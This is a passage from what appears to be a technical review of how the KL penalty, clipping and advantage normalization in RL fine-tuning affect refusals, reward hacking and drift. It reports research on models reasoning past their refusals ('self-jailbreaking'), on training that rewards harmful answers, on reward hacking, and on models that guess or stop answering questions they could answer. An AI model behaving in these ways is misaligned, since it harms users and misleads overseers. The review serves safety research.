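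Pooled across all the RLVR models, the harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006). After supervised fine-tuning, it rose by 0.828. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The paper concludes that RLVR maintains safety guardrails.

The models appear less uniform when viewed separately. The table shows each model's overall share of harmful responses, which is the average of its published rates for the five collections, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

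| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
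| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The pooled harmful-response rate fell only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with weak safeguards that gave harmful responses to 60% of the prompts. The rate rose in all four of the other RLVR models, by an average of 2.4 points. The 32B model started out safest and had the largest rise. Its rate on I-BeaverTails went from 0.099 ± 0.009 to 0.157 ± 0.012, a gap of almost four standard errors. Its rates on the other collections barely changed, but none of those has more than 178 prompts, too few to detect a rise of this size.

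The maths models may have improved without refusing more often. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short responses as harmful, so a model can also score better by giving less useful answers. In the REINFORCE++ run, the harmful-response rate on I-BeaverTails fell from 63% to 38%, but the other evaluator's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76.

Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it also improved the 32B model's maths scores far less. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 81.6% to 82.2% after RLVR, compared with 91.6% and 93.2% after the two supervised runs. On AIME 2024, the RLVR model went from 13.3% to 16.7%, one more problem out of 30, while the supervised models scored above 50%. RLVR barely changed the 32B model, so the model had little opportunity to lose its refusals. The Qwen2.5-7B run is a better test because the model improved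 more: its MATH500 accuracy rose by 13.6 points, while its rate of harmful responses rose by only 2.6 points.

These results don't show what happens without the KL penalty, because every run that Cho and colleagues trained themselves kept one, with β = 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. Penalties this weak should offer little protection, so the results are tentative evidence that refusals mostly survive without much of it. But even a weak penalty changed how a model reasoned in the AI Security Institute's coding experiments, so we can't assume that runs without one would give the same results. The paper's comparison of GRPO with REINFORCE++ also doesn't show how a value model affects refusals, since neither algorithm has one.

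### Runs with the penalty removed

Papers that do remove the penalty tend to evaluate the model only on the target task. *iGRPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO for mathematical reasoning, tried several values of β between 0 and 0.001. It found that keeping the penalty improved accuracy only marginally and recommends β = 0 as the simpler choice, but the ablation did not measure refusals.

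Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing experiment in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, using GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. The tasks were IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). After each run, they measured how much accuracy the model had lost on the tasks it had not trained on, including two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

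Training with and without the penalty produced similar gains on the target task and similarly little forgetting on other tasks, except for Llama trained on IFEval, where the results differed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 8B Llama model's scores on the other tasks by 28 to 39 points, while GRPO lowered them by 3.4 points after training on IFEval and not at all after training on MMLU or Countdown.

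This is direct evidence that something other than the penalty keeps forgetting low, but weaker evidence about refusals, because each result averages the two safety collections with maths, knowledge or instruction-following tasks. After training on Countdown, for instance, the average covers five other tasks, so a 10-point loss on one safety collection would lower it by only 2 points, and a gain elsewhere could cancel that drop. Reporting the two collections separately for each arm would come close to answering the question for models of this size.

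Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the source of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current outputs, so each update mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it already does. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text it might never have produced. When they regenerated the supervised data from the current model at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. *RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring drift. It finds that KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicts forgetting, and that models trained on their own outputs reach the same accuracy with much less divergence. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. If the data source does explain the low forgetting, reinforcement learning already limits drift,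 which would explain why an added penalty often seems to do nothing.

The Olmo team's runs with rule-based rewards are probably another case of training without the penalty. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 3 models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 35.1% for the model trained on maths and 25.7% for the model trained on code. On AILuminate, a similar set of requests, training on maths raised the rate from 35.4% to 39.2%. These changes are small or favourable, but a base model has few refusals to lose because it has had no safety training.

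In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when the reward favoured harmful answers, training without the KL term removed more refusals than training with it, and gave the highest score for general usefulness. Benign training is different because a maths or coding reward does not favour harmful answers over the reference policy's refusals.

### Models that reason past their refusals

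Other researchers have found that models refuse far less often after training that was meant only to improve reasoning. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to the models they came from. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful. The original models complied less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models complied 60–95% of the time.

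The models could still recognise the requests as harmful, classifying them correctly as safe or unsafe 95–99% of the time when asked. But in answering them, the models often produced reasoning that justified helping. One model, asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounts for 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

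They tested whether these excuses cause the compliance or merely accompany it. Whenever a sentence contained one, they had the model rewrite it until the excuse was gone, keeping all the earlier reasoning the same, and compared the model's internal activity after each version. The original sentences moved that activity toward compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. In a separate test, strengthening the internal signal for harmfulness straight after an excuse brought refusals back.

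These results conflict less with those of Cho and colleagues than they appear to, because most of the models had learned by supervised fine-tuning. Five of the nine had used only that method, one had combined it with reinforcement learning, and the training of another was unknown. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron model, started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Its training recipe, ProRL, keeps a KL penalty, but a penalty toward a model that complies with harmful requests does not restore refusals. The only clear test of reinforcement learning alone is UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths. It also showed the large rise, so refusals do not always survive this kind of training.

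Long reasoning can weaken refusals even without further training. Latif and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on and off, leaving the parameters unchanged. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest rise could be due to chance. If the effect is similar in larger Qwen3 models, it is too small to explain the jump in UniReason. Still, two arms of an ablation can differ in safety simply because one learned to reason at greater length.

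Yong and Bach did not vary the KL term. Supervised fine-tuning normally has none, and they used the two reinforcement learning models as released. As a remedy, they retrained a 7B model on its original 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 worked examples of considering a harmful request and declining it. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on maths and science questions. On WildJailbreak, where requests are disguised to get past refusals, it fell less, from 90.7% to 19.7%.

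Limiting drift can also help restore refusals. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 prompts, half of them harmful, rewarding it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. Their optimizer tries random changes to the parameters and moves toward those that score well. In one arm, an extra term pulled the parameters back toward their starting values. On new harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with this term and to 13.8% without it. Maths accuracy was nearly the same, at 92.5% with the term and 91.5% without it. However, each arm had only one training run, and the same language model supplied the reward and judged the results.

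A strict KL penalty during safety training may have the opposite effect. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the penalty's coefficient, β, at that stage, within a range that preserved helpfulness. Policies that moved further from their reference during safety training kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. The penalty can only preserve refusals that the reference already has, so it may hinder a model that is still learning to refuse.

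### Unanswerable questions

Declining a question that has no answer is another kind of refusal, and maths training threatens it much more directly. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO for 200 steps, with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) subtracted from the reward. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

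They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. On all three test sets, each model declined a smaller share of the questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% afterwards.

This happened because every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned zero reward, while a wild guess was occasionally right. Cho and colleagues' independence assumption therefore fails on the training prompts. Suppose a model declines 30% of the time on a hard problem and is right 5% of the time when it tries. At the penalized optimum with β = 0.1, it would still decline 21% of the time. With β = 0.001, the factor in favour of trying is e^50, and the model would effectively never decline. The model then also guesses on questions where declining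 is the only correct response.

The remedy was again to change the data. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths: ordinary / 10% mix | Declined, unanswerable facts: ordinary / 10% mix | Correct, AMC 2023 maths: ordinary / 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 55% / 47% |
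| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 57% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 15% / 12% |

The smallest model needed a 30% mix before it declined reliably. The others learned quickly, and the refusals generalised from maths to factual questions such as where all the aliens are. Part of this may be over-refusal. Every answerable test set was mathematical, so the tests could not show whether a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions also declined many ordinary ones. Some of the Qwen models' drop of 7 to 10 points on AMC 2023 could also come from problems they wrongly declined.

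Song and colleagues changed the training data but not the KL term. In their runs, a KL penalty of β = 0.001 did not preserve refusals. Removing the penalty might have made little difference because so few refusals remained, and the calculation above suggests that preserving these refusals would take a penalty about a hundred times stronger.

### When abstaining disables the KL penalty

Punishing wrong answers, an obvious fix, can make a model stop answering altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen, even with a KL penalty, when a model earns +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under these rewards, an ideal reasoner would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

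Let p be the probability that the model attempts a question, v = log(p/(1 − p)) the adjustable number behind it, and v₀ the value of v in the reference policy. If the model answers correctly with probability q, the gradient of the penalized objective with respect to v is

p(1 − p) · [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the pull back toward the reference. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both, so both approach zero when the model nearly always abstains. Suppose the reference attempts 88% of questions. The pull toward it, as a multiple of β, is 0.50 when the model attempts 50% of questions, 0.065 when it attempts 1%, and 0.001 when it attempts 0.01%. The pull shrinks because the trainer estimates the penalty from the policy's own outputs, and a model that never answers produces no answers for the penalty to encourage.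 A penalty averaged over the reference policy's outputs would not shrink this way.

For a model to stop answering questions it can answer, fading gradients are not enough. The questions must also share parameters, and answering everything must lose points on average. If each question had its own adjustable number, a sufficiently weak penalty would let each number settle on the correct side of the threshold. When these conditions hold, training lowers the probability of answering every question, including easy ones. The average reward meanwhile rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

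Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three seeds. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped attempting questions it could still answer. In a control arm that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty unchanged, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients of the reward and the penalty were both practically zero. In a single run, a 7B model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

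In the paper's simulations, changing the KL penalty's coefficient β a hundredfold left the course of the collapse almost unchanged. Ablating the penalty in this setting would therefore probably show no effect on reward or on refusals. That finding would be correct for this failure but misleading about the penalty in general. The result also comes from a narrow setting, in which the model chose between answering and abstaining with its first token and the training questions were selected so that answering everything would lose points. Nobody has shown the same collapse with refusals written in ordinary prose.

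Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and it earns reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence. When the model is in use, the developer withholds its low-confidence answers. With this method, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered in use rose from 47% to about 80%.

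## Clipping and the size of policy updates

Clipping removes the incentive to make large changes to a token's probability in one round of training, but large changes can still happen. The best evidence that clipping restrains reward hacking comes from image generation, where repairing faulty clipping gave better images at the same training score. Experiments on language models have mostly measured accuracy and the variety of outputs.

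### One clipped update

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and ε = 0.2. The table shows the token's contribution to PPO's clipped objective at several later probabilities.

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Contribution | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes up |
| +1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Pushes up |
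| −1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Pushes down |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Pushes down |

The gradient vanishes only when the probability has risen above 0.12 with a positive advantage or fallen below 0.08 with a negative one. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, the gradient remains and can still correct it.

A token's probability can still overshoot these limits. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first optimization step is the same as it would be without clipping. If the learning rate is high, that step might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.15. Clipping then stops the objective from pushing it further but does not bring it back within the limit. The limit also resets every round, so a probability that grows 20% per round goes from 0.10 to 0.62 in ten rounds.

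Some trainers take only one optimization step per batch. The ratio is then always 1 when they compute the gradient, so clipping has no effect. An ablation of clipping in such a run would find no difference, but that result would not show whether clipping matters in runs that reuse their samples.

### Measuring distance as well as reward

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested whether clipping keeps successive policies close together. They trained simulated robots with PPO and with its predecessor TRPO, which directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. The standard PPO code also included features that the original PPO paper barely described, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They ran both algorithms with and without these extras, and also ran PPO with the extras but no clipping.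 The table shows average reward on three tasks, with each figure based on at least 80 trained agents.

| Arm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Training with the extras but no clipping earned higher rewards on all three tasks than training with clipping but no extras, although the confidence intervals overlap on Walker2d. Reward doesn't measure whether clipping kept the policy updates small, so the researchers also recorded the largest probability ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies.

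The largest ratio regularly exceeded PPO's limit of 1 + ε, yet the average divergence stayed small. The divergence rose during training without the extras, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions used clipping, so clipping alone could not explain how far the policy moved. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the size of the updates depends heavily on the optimizer and the extras.

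The rewards show that other settings can largely replace clipping on these tasks, but not that clipping has no effect. The arms without clipping used learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO, and a lower learning rate also keeps updates small. They therefore don't test what happens when clipping is removed and the learning rate is left unchanged. The discussion of the divergence curves covers only TRPO and the clipped versions of PPO, so it does not show how far the unclipped policies moved.

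The design is still a good model for ablations because the researchers measured what clipping was supposed to control. They repeated the distance measurements on data held out from the updates and found similar results. They also varied the extras separately from the algorithm. Comparing only standard PPO with plain TRPO would have suggested that clipping gave PPO a 501-point lead on Walker2d, but giving TRPO the extras cut that lead to 242 points. On Humanoid, adding the extras put TRPO ahead of PPO.

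*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends tracking an approximate KL divergence between policies in ordinary training, because a policy can change destructively even with clipping. For a safety question, the corresponding measurement would be the rate of hacking or refusals, since a short distance between successive policies does not determine either rate.

### Faulty clipping in image models

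In image generation, clipping can fail to restrain the updates that most need it. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often clipping acted in Flow-GRPO, the image-training method in the KL ablation discussed earlier. The ratio never exceeded the upper limit, and it fell below the lower limit almost only at the final step of generation. Clipping therefore restrained some updates against low-scoring images but none in favour of high-scoring ones.

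The reason lies in how the ratio behaves when each step is a draw from a normal distribution. Let d be the distance between the old and new means, measured in standard deviations of the added noise. For a step sampled from the old policy,

log ρ = d·z − d²/2

where z is a standard normal random number. The average of log ρ is −d²/2 and its standard deviation is d, so the average sits d/2 standard deviations below zero. At d = 0.1, about 48% of ratios are above 1. At d = 4, only 2.3% are, and the upper limit hardly ever applies.

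The average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence for any policy, including a language model, so this shift probably doesn't come from the difference between normal distributions and token probabilities, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues give. A more likely explanation is that one step of image generation changes thousands of values at once, so many tiny changes add up to a large d. The ratios in the paper mostly lie within 0.001 of 1, which fits this explanation if the code averages the log-ratio over all those values. Averaging shrinks the shift and the spread by the same factor.

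The spread of the ratios also depends on the noise level, so a single clipping range rarely acts in the early, noisy steps and acts too often in the late ones. GRPO-Guard adds the missing d²/2 back to the log-ratio to centre the ratios, then multiplies the result by the size of the noise to make their spread more even. It also reweights the gradients, whose size had varied about twentyfold between steps. After these changes, clipping acted about equally often at the upper and lower limits.

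The next table compares GRPO-Guard with the methods it modifies, Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the similar DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The gold score averages three measures of image quality and preference, scaled so that the starting model scores 1.

| Model and task | Proxy: original | Proxy: GRPO-Guard | Gold: original | Gold: GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
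| SD 3.5, composition | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, preference | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, composition | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The proxy scores are nearly equal, but GRPO-Guard has the higher gold score in all five rows. Human evaluators, who compared 100 pairs of images, also preferred its image quality. Some reward hacking remained with GRPO-Guard, since the gold score on Stable Diffusion's composition task still fell to 0.89.

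The table does not isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO-Guard also changed the gradient weights and used a lower learning rate (0.0001 or 0.0002, compared with 0.0003 for the original methods). A further experiment on the text task separated the changes. Re-centring the ratios substantially reduced the fall in gold score, and evening out their spread reduced it further. Evening out the spread also slightly slowed the rise in proxy score, because more high-scoring images reached the upper clipping limit. This experiment is better evidence than the table that working clipping restrains hacking, though the paper reports the results only as training curves.

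Removing the upper clipping limit from Flow-GRPO would have changed nothing, because no ratio ever reached it. A researcher who ran that ablation might have concluded that image models do not need clipping, even though the experiment would not have tested clipping that worked.

### Limiting the divergence directly

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-DPPO* that, even after re-centring, each ratio is a noisy measure of how far the policy has moved because it comes from one random sample. For example, if the KL divergence between two normal distributions is only 0.02, about 31% of ratios fall outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 by chance.

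Flow-DPPO replaces the ratio limit with a limit on the divergence, which is exactly d²/2 and can be computed without extra sampling. It blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the sample's probability has already moved in the direction that the advantage favours. Training collapsed without the second condition, which lets through updates that bring the policy back.

The researchers trained models on GenEval2, a newer composition benchmark, and scored the models' images on unrelated prompts with PickScore and HPSv2, two predictors of human preference. They also measured the KL divergence from the model before training.

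| Model and arm | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts | KL from start (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, before training | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0 |
| SD 3.5, Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 2.34 |
| SD 3.5, GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 | 2.05 |
| SD 3.5, Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 | 1.16 |
| FLUX.2 9B, before training | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| FLUX.2 9B, Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
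| FLUX.2 9B, GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| FLUX.2 9B, Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |

On FLUX.2, the three trained models are within 2.3 points of each other on GenEval2 but differ much more on other prompts. On those prompts, GRPO-Guard does worse than plain Flow-GRPO and even the untrained model. The settings may be partly responsible, because Ping and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 throughout, higher than Wang and colleagues had used for GRPO-Guard. Either way, the benefit of repaired clipping evidently depends on the model or the training settings.

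Flow-DPPO limits only the change within each round, yet it ended closest to the starting model in both cases. A well-targeted limit on each step can therefore reduce total drift, but it does not guarantee this. With a different sampling method on FLUX.2, Flow-DPPO drifted further than its baseline (0.68 against 0.24). On FLUX.1-dev, plain Flow-GRPO scored slightly higher than Flow-DPPO on both preference measures for other prompts. In a run with several rewards, adding a moderate KL penalty toward the starting model to Flow-DPPO also reduced early reward hacking, so the penalty was still useful alongside the divergence limit.

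### Random rewards and clipping bias

A dispute about mathematical training raises the possibility that clipping also affects what a model learns. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards assigned at random. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. They attributed the gain from random rewards to a bias caused by clipping.

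Without clipping, random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. With clipping, a token that has risen past its upper limit responds only to negative advantages, and one that has fallen past its lower limit responds only to positive ones. On average, this pulls tokens back toward their probabilities at the start of the round. But a token that starts at 0.90 can fall past its lower limit of 0.72 and can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so on average clipping only pulls it upward. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

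Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and it is more accurate when it does. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and after training on random rewards, about 95% did. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this useful habit, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues then removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other setups they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. None of these runs reproduced the rise in accuracy and code use over 650 steps. But with other random seeds, unclipped runs sometimes improved and sometimes declined.

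Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They copied most of the settings but used a prompt that asked the model to put its final answer in a box. Their unclipped runs often improved, while some clipped runs declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the objective was at most about one-seventeenth the size of the rest.

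The size comparison is weaker evidence against clipping bias than it seems, because random noise partly cancels over time while a consistent bias accumulates. Suppose each step adds random noise of size 17 and a steady bias of size 1. After n steps, the noise has grown to about 17√n and the bias to n, so they are equal after 289 steps, which is close to the 300 steps Shao and colleagues used. The conflicting runs are better evidence, but both groups saw large differences between seeds, and the prompts differed.

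Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong, because these models produce mostly correct answers and lose less when rewards are wrong. If n of G sampled answers are correct, their formula gives an average loss of n(G − n)/G in the advantage of correct answers, which is all the advantage those answers would have received from accurate rewards. Random rewards therefore still do not favour correct answers on average. The formula may explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why accuracy rises.

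Memorization is another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems, and that clipping helped it retrieve the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

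Two other experiments offer only partial evidence on this question. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded answers for their format and length and still found large gains with clipping disabled. But those rewards carry information about the answer, so the experiment does not test random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but had little effect or caused harm when the prompts were ordinary chat requests. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues keeps the clipping explanation, while *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved.

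### Effects that accuracy does not show

The evidence that clipping changes the variety of a model's outputs is more consistent. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, although accuracy could improve in either case. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two clipping limits separately in three matched runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards. Removing the upper limit raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts but left average accuracy about the same, so comparing average accuracy alone would have missed the benefit.

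Removing clipping can also cause a failure that appears only later. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model without clipping and saw its accuracy rise from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. An ablation that stopped at step 100 would have made the removal look safe.

None of these language-model comparisons measured whether removing clipping made a model refuse fewer harmful requests or hack its rewards more often. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters without clipping, but its reasoning experiments also compare accuracy on maths and science benchmarks. The clipped method there, GRPO, was the one that collapsed when the researchers greatly increased the number of iterations.

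The random-reward dispute does not fill this gap, since strengthening a habit of writing code is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The same mechanism could in principle strengthen refusals in a model that usually refuses, or cheating in one that usually cheats. A useful test would have to reuse each batch for several updates and record how often clipping acts, because finding no change in refusals would mean little if clipping had rarely been active.

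## Advantage normalization and the value model

An ablation scored only by reward can also hide the harm a component does. In several experiments, removing the division in advantage normalization barely changed the training score but gave better pictures or higher accuracy on new problems. There is much less evidence on the value model. Researchers have compared scores and compute use with and without one, but apparently not reward hacking, drift or refusals.

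### How the division amplifies noise

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to one prompt 0, 0.5 and 1, and three answers to another prompt 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The answers to the first prompt clearly differ in quality, but the answers to the second may be equally good, with the gaps due only to errors in the reward model. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so both groups get the same advantages.

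| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 |

The division rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much the group counts relative to others in the batch, but not which of its answers has the highest advantage. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each reward as true quality plus noise and point out that every normalized group has the same variance, even if most of that variance is noise.

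Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. In half the groups, true answer quality has a standard deviation of 0.41, and in the other half all the answers are equally good. Noise then makes up about 2% of the total squared advantage if advantages aren't divided by their group's standard deviation, and about half if they are.

Graded rewards are especially prone to this problem. In Flow-GRPO's text task, suppose 23 of 24 images spell a 20-letter sign correctly and the automatic reader finds one wrong letter in the last image. That image scores 0.95, and its advantage after the division is −4.8. If it had no correct letters, it would score 0 and still get −4.8. Without the division, the two advantages would be −0.05 and −0.96.

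### Better images without the division

*GARDO* tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Flow-GRPO's text and composition tasks. The baseline arms had no KL penalty (β = 0), so they differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. In the table, HPSv3 is a predictor of human preference, and diversity is the average distance between pictures drawn for the same prompt, measured with features from an image-recognition network.

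| Task and arm | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (text / composition) | 0.58 / 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, with division | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, no division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text, no division, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
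| Composition, with division | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Composition, no division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Composition, no division, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Composition, GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Task score slightly favors the division, which is one point ahead on both tasks. But removing it improved all four other measures on both tasks, as well as PickScore and ClipScore, which the table leaves out. These comparisons come from only two pairs of arms, and the paper gives no figures for variation between runs.

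On composition, the improvement was also small compared with the damage from training. HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 with the division and to 6.91 without it, so removing the division avoided only 6% of the loss. On the text task, removing it avoided about half of the fall in Aesthetic Score and a third of the fall in diversity.

Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented nearly all of the damage but lowered the task score by 6 points on text and 13 on composition after the same number of steps. GARDO's own method is designed to avoid this drop. At the start of training it penalizes only 10% of images, those that the training reward ranks much higher than Aesthetic Score and ImageReward do. It also replaces the reference model with the current policy at least every 100 steps and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. This kept the task scores high and left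 quality close to its starting level. But it uses Aesthetic Score and ImageReward during training, so HPSv3 and diversity are better tests of the method.

A separate experiment shows why a more flexible penalty might be useful. Models trained to draw one to nine objects were tested on drawing ten, which the starting model managed 1% of the time. After training, the success rate was 9% with a fixed penalty of β = 0.04, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

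### Quality and variety in text

Li and colleagues removed the division when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chat prompts. A reward model scored the quality of each answer. In two of the three setups, they multiplied this score by a measure of how much the answer differed from others to the same prompt, either in wording or in meaning. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. The last column counts answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety. Each cell gives the result with the division, then without it.

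| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
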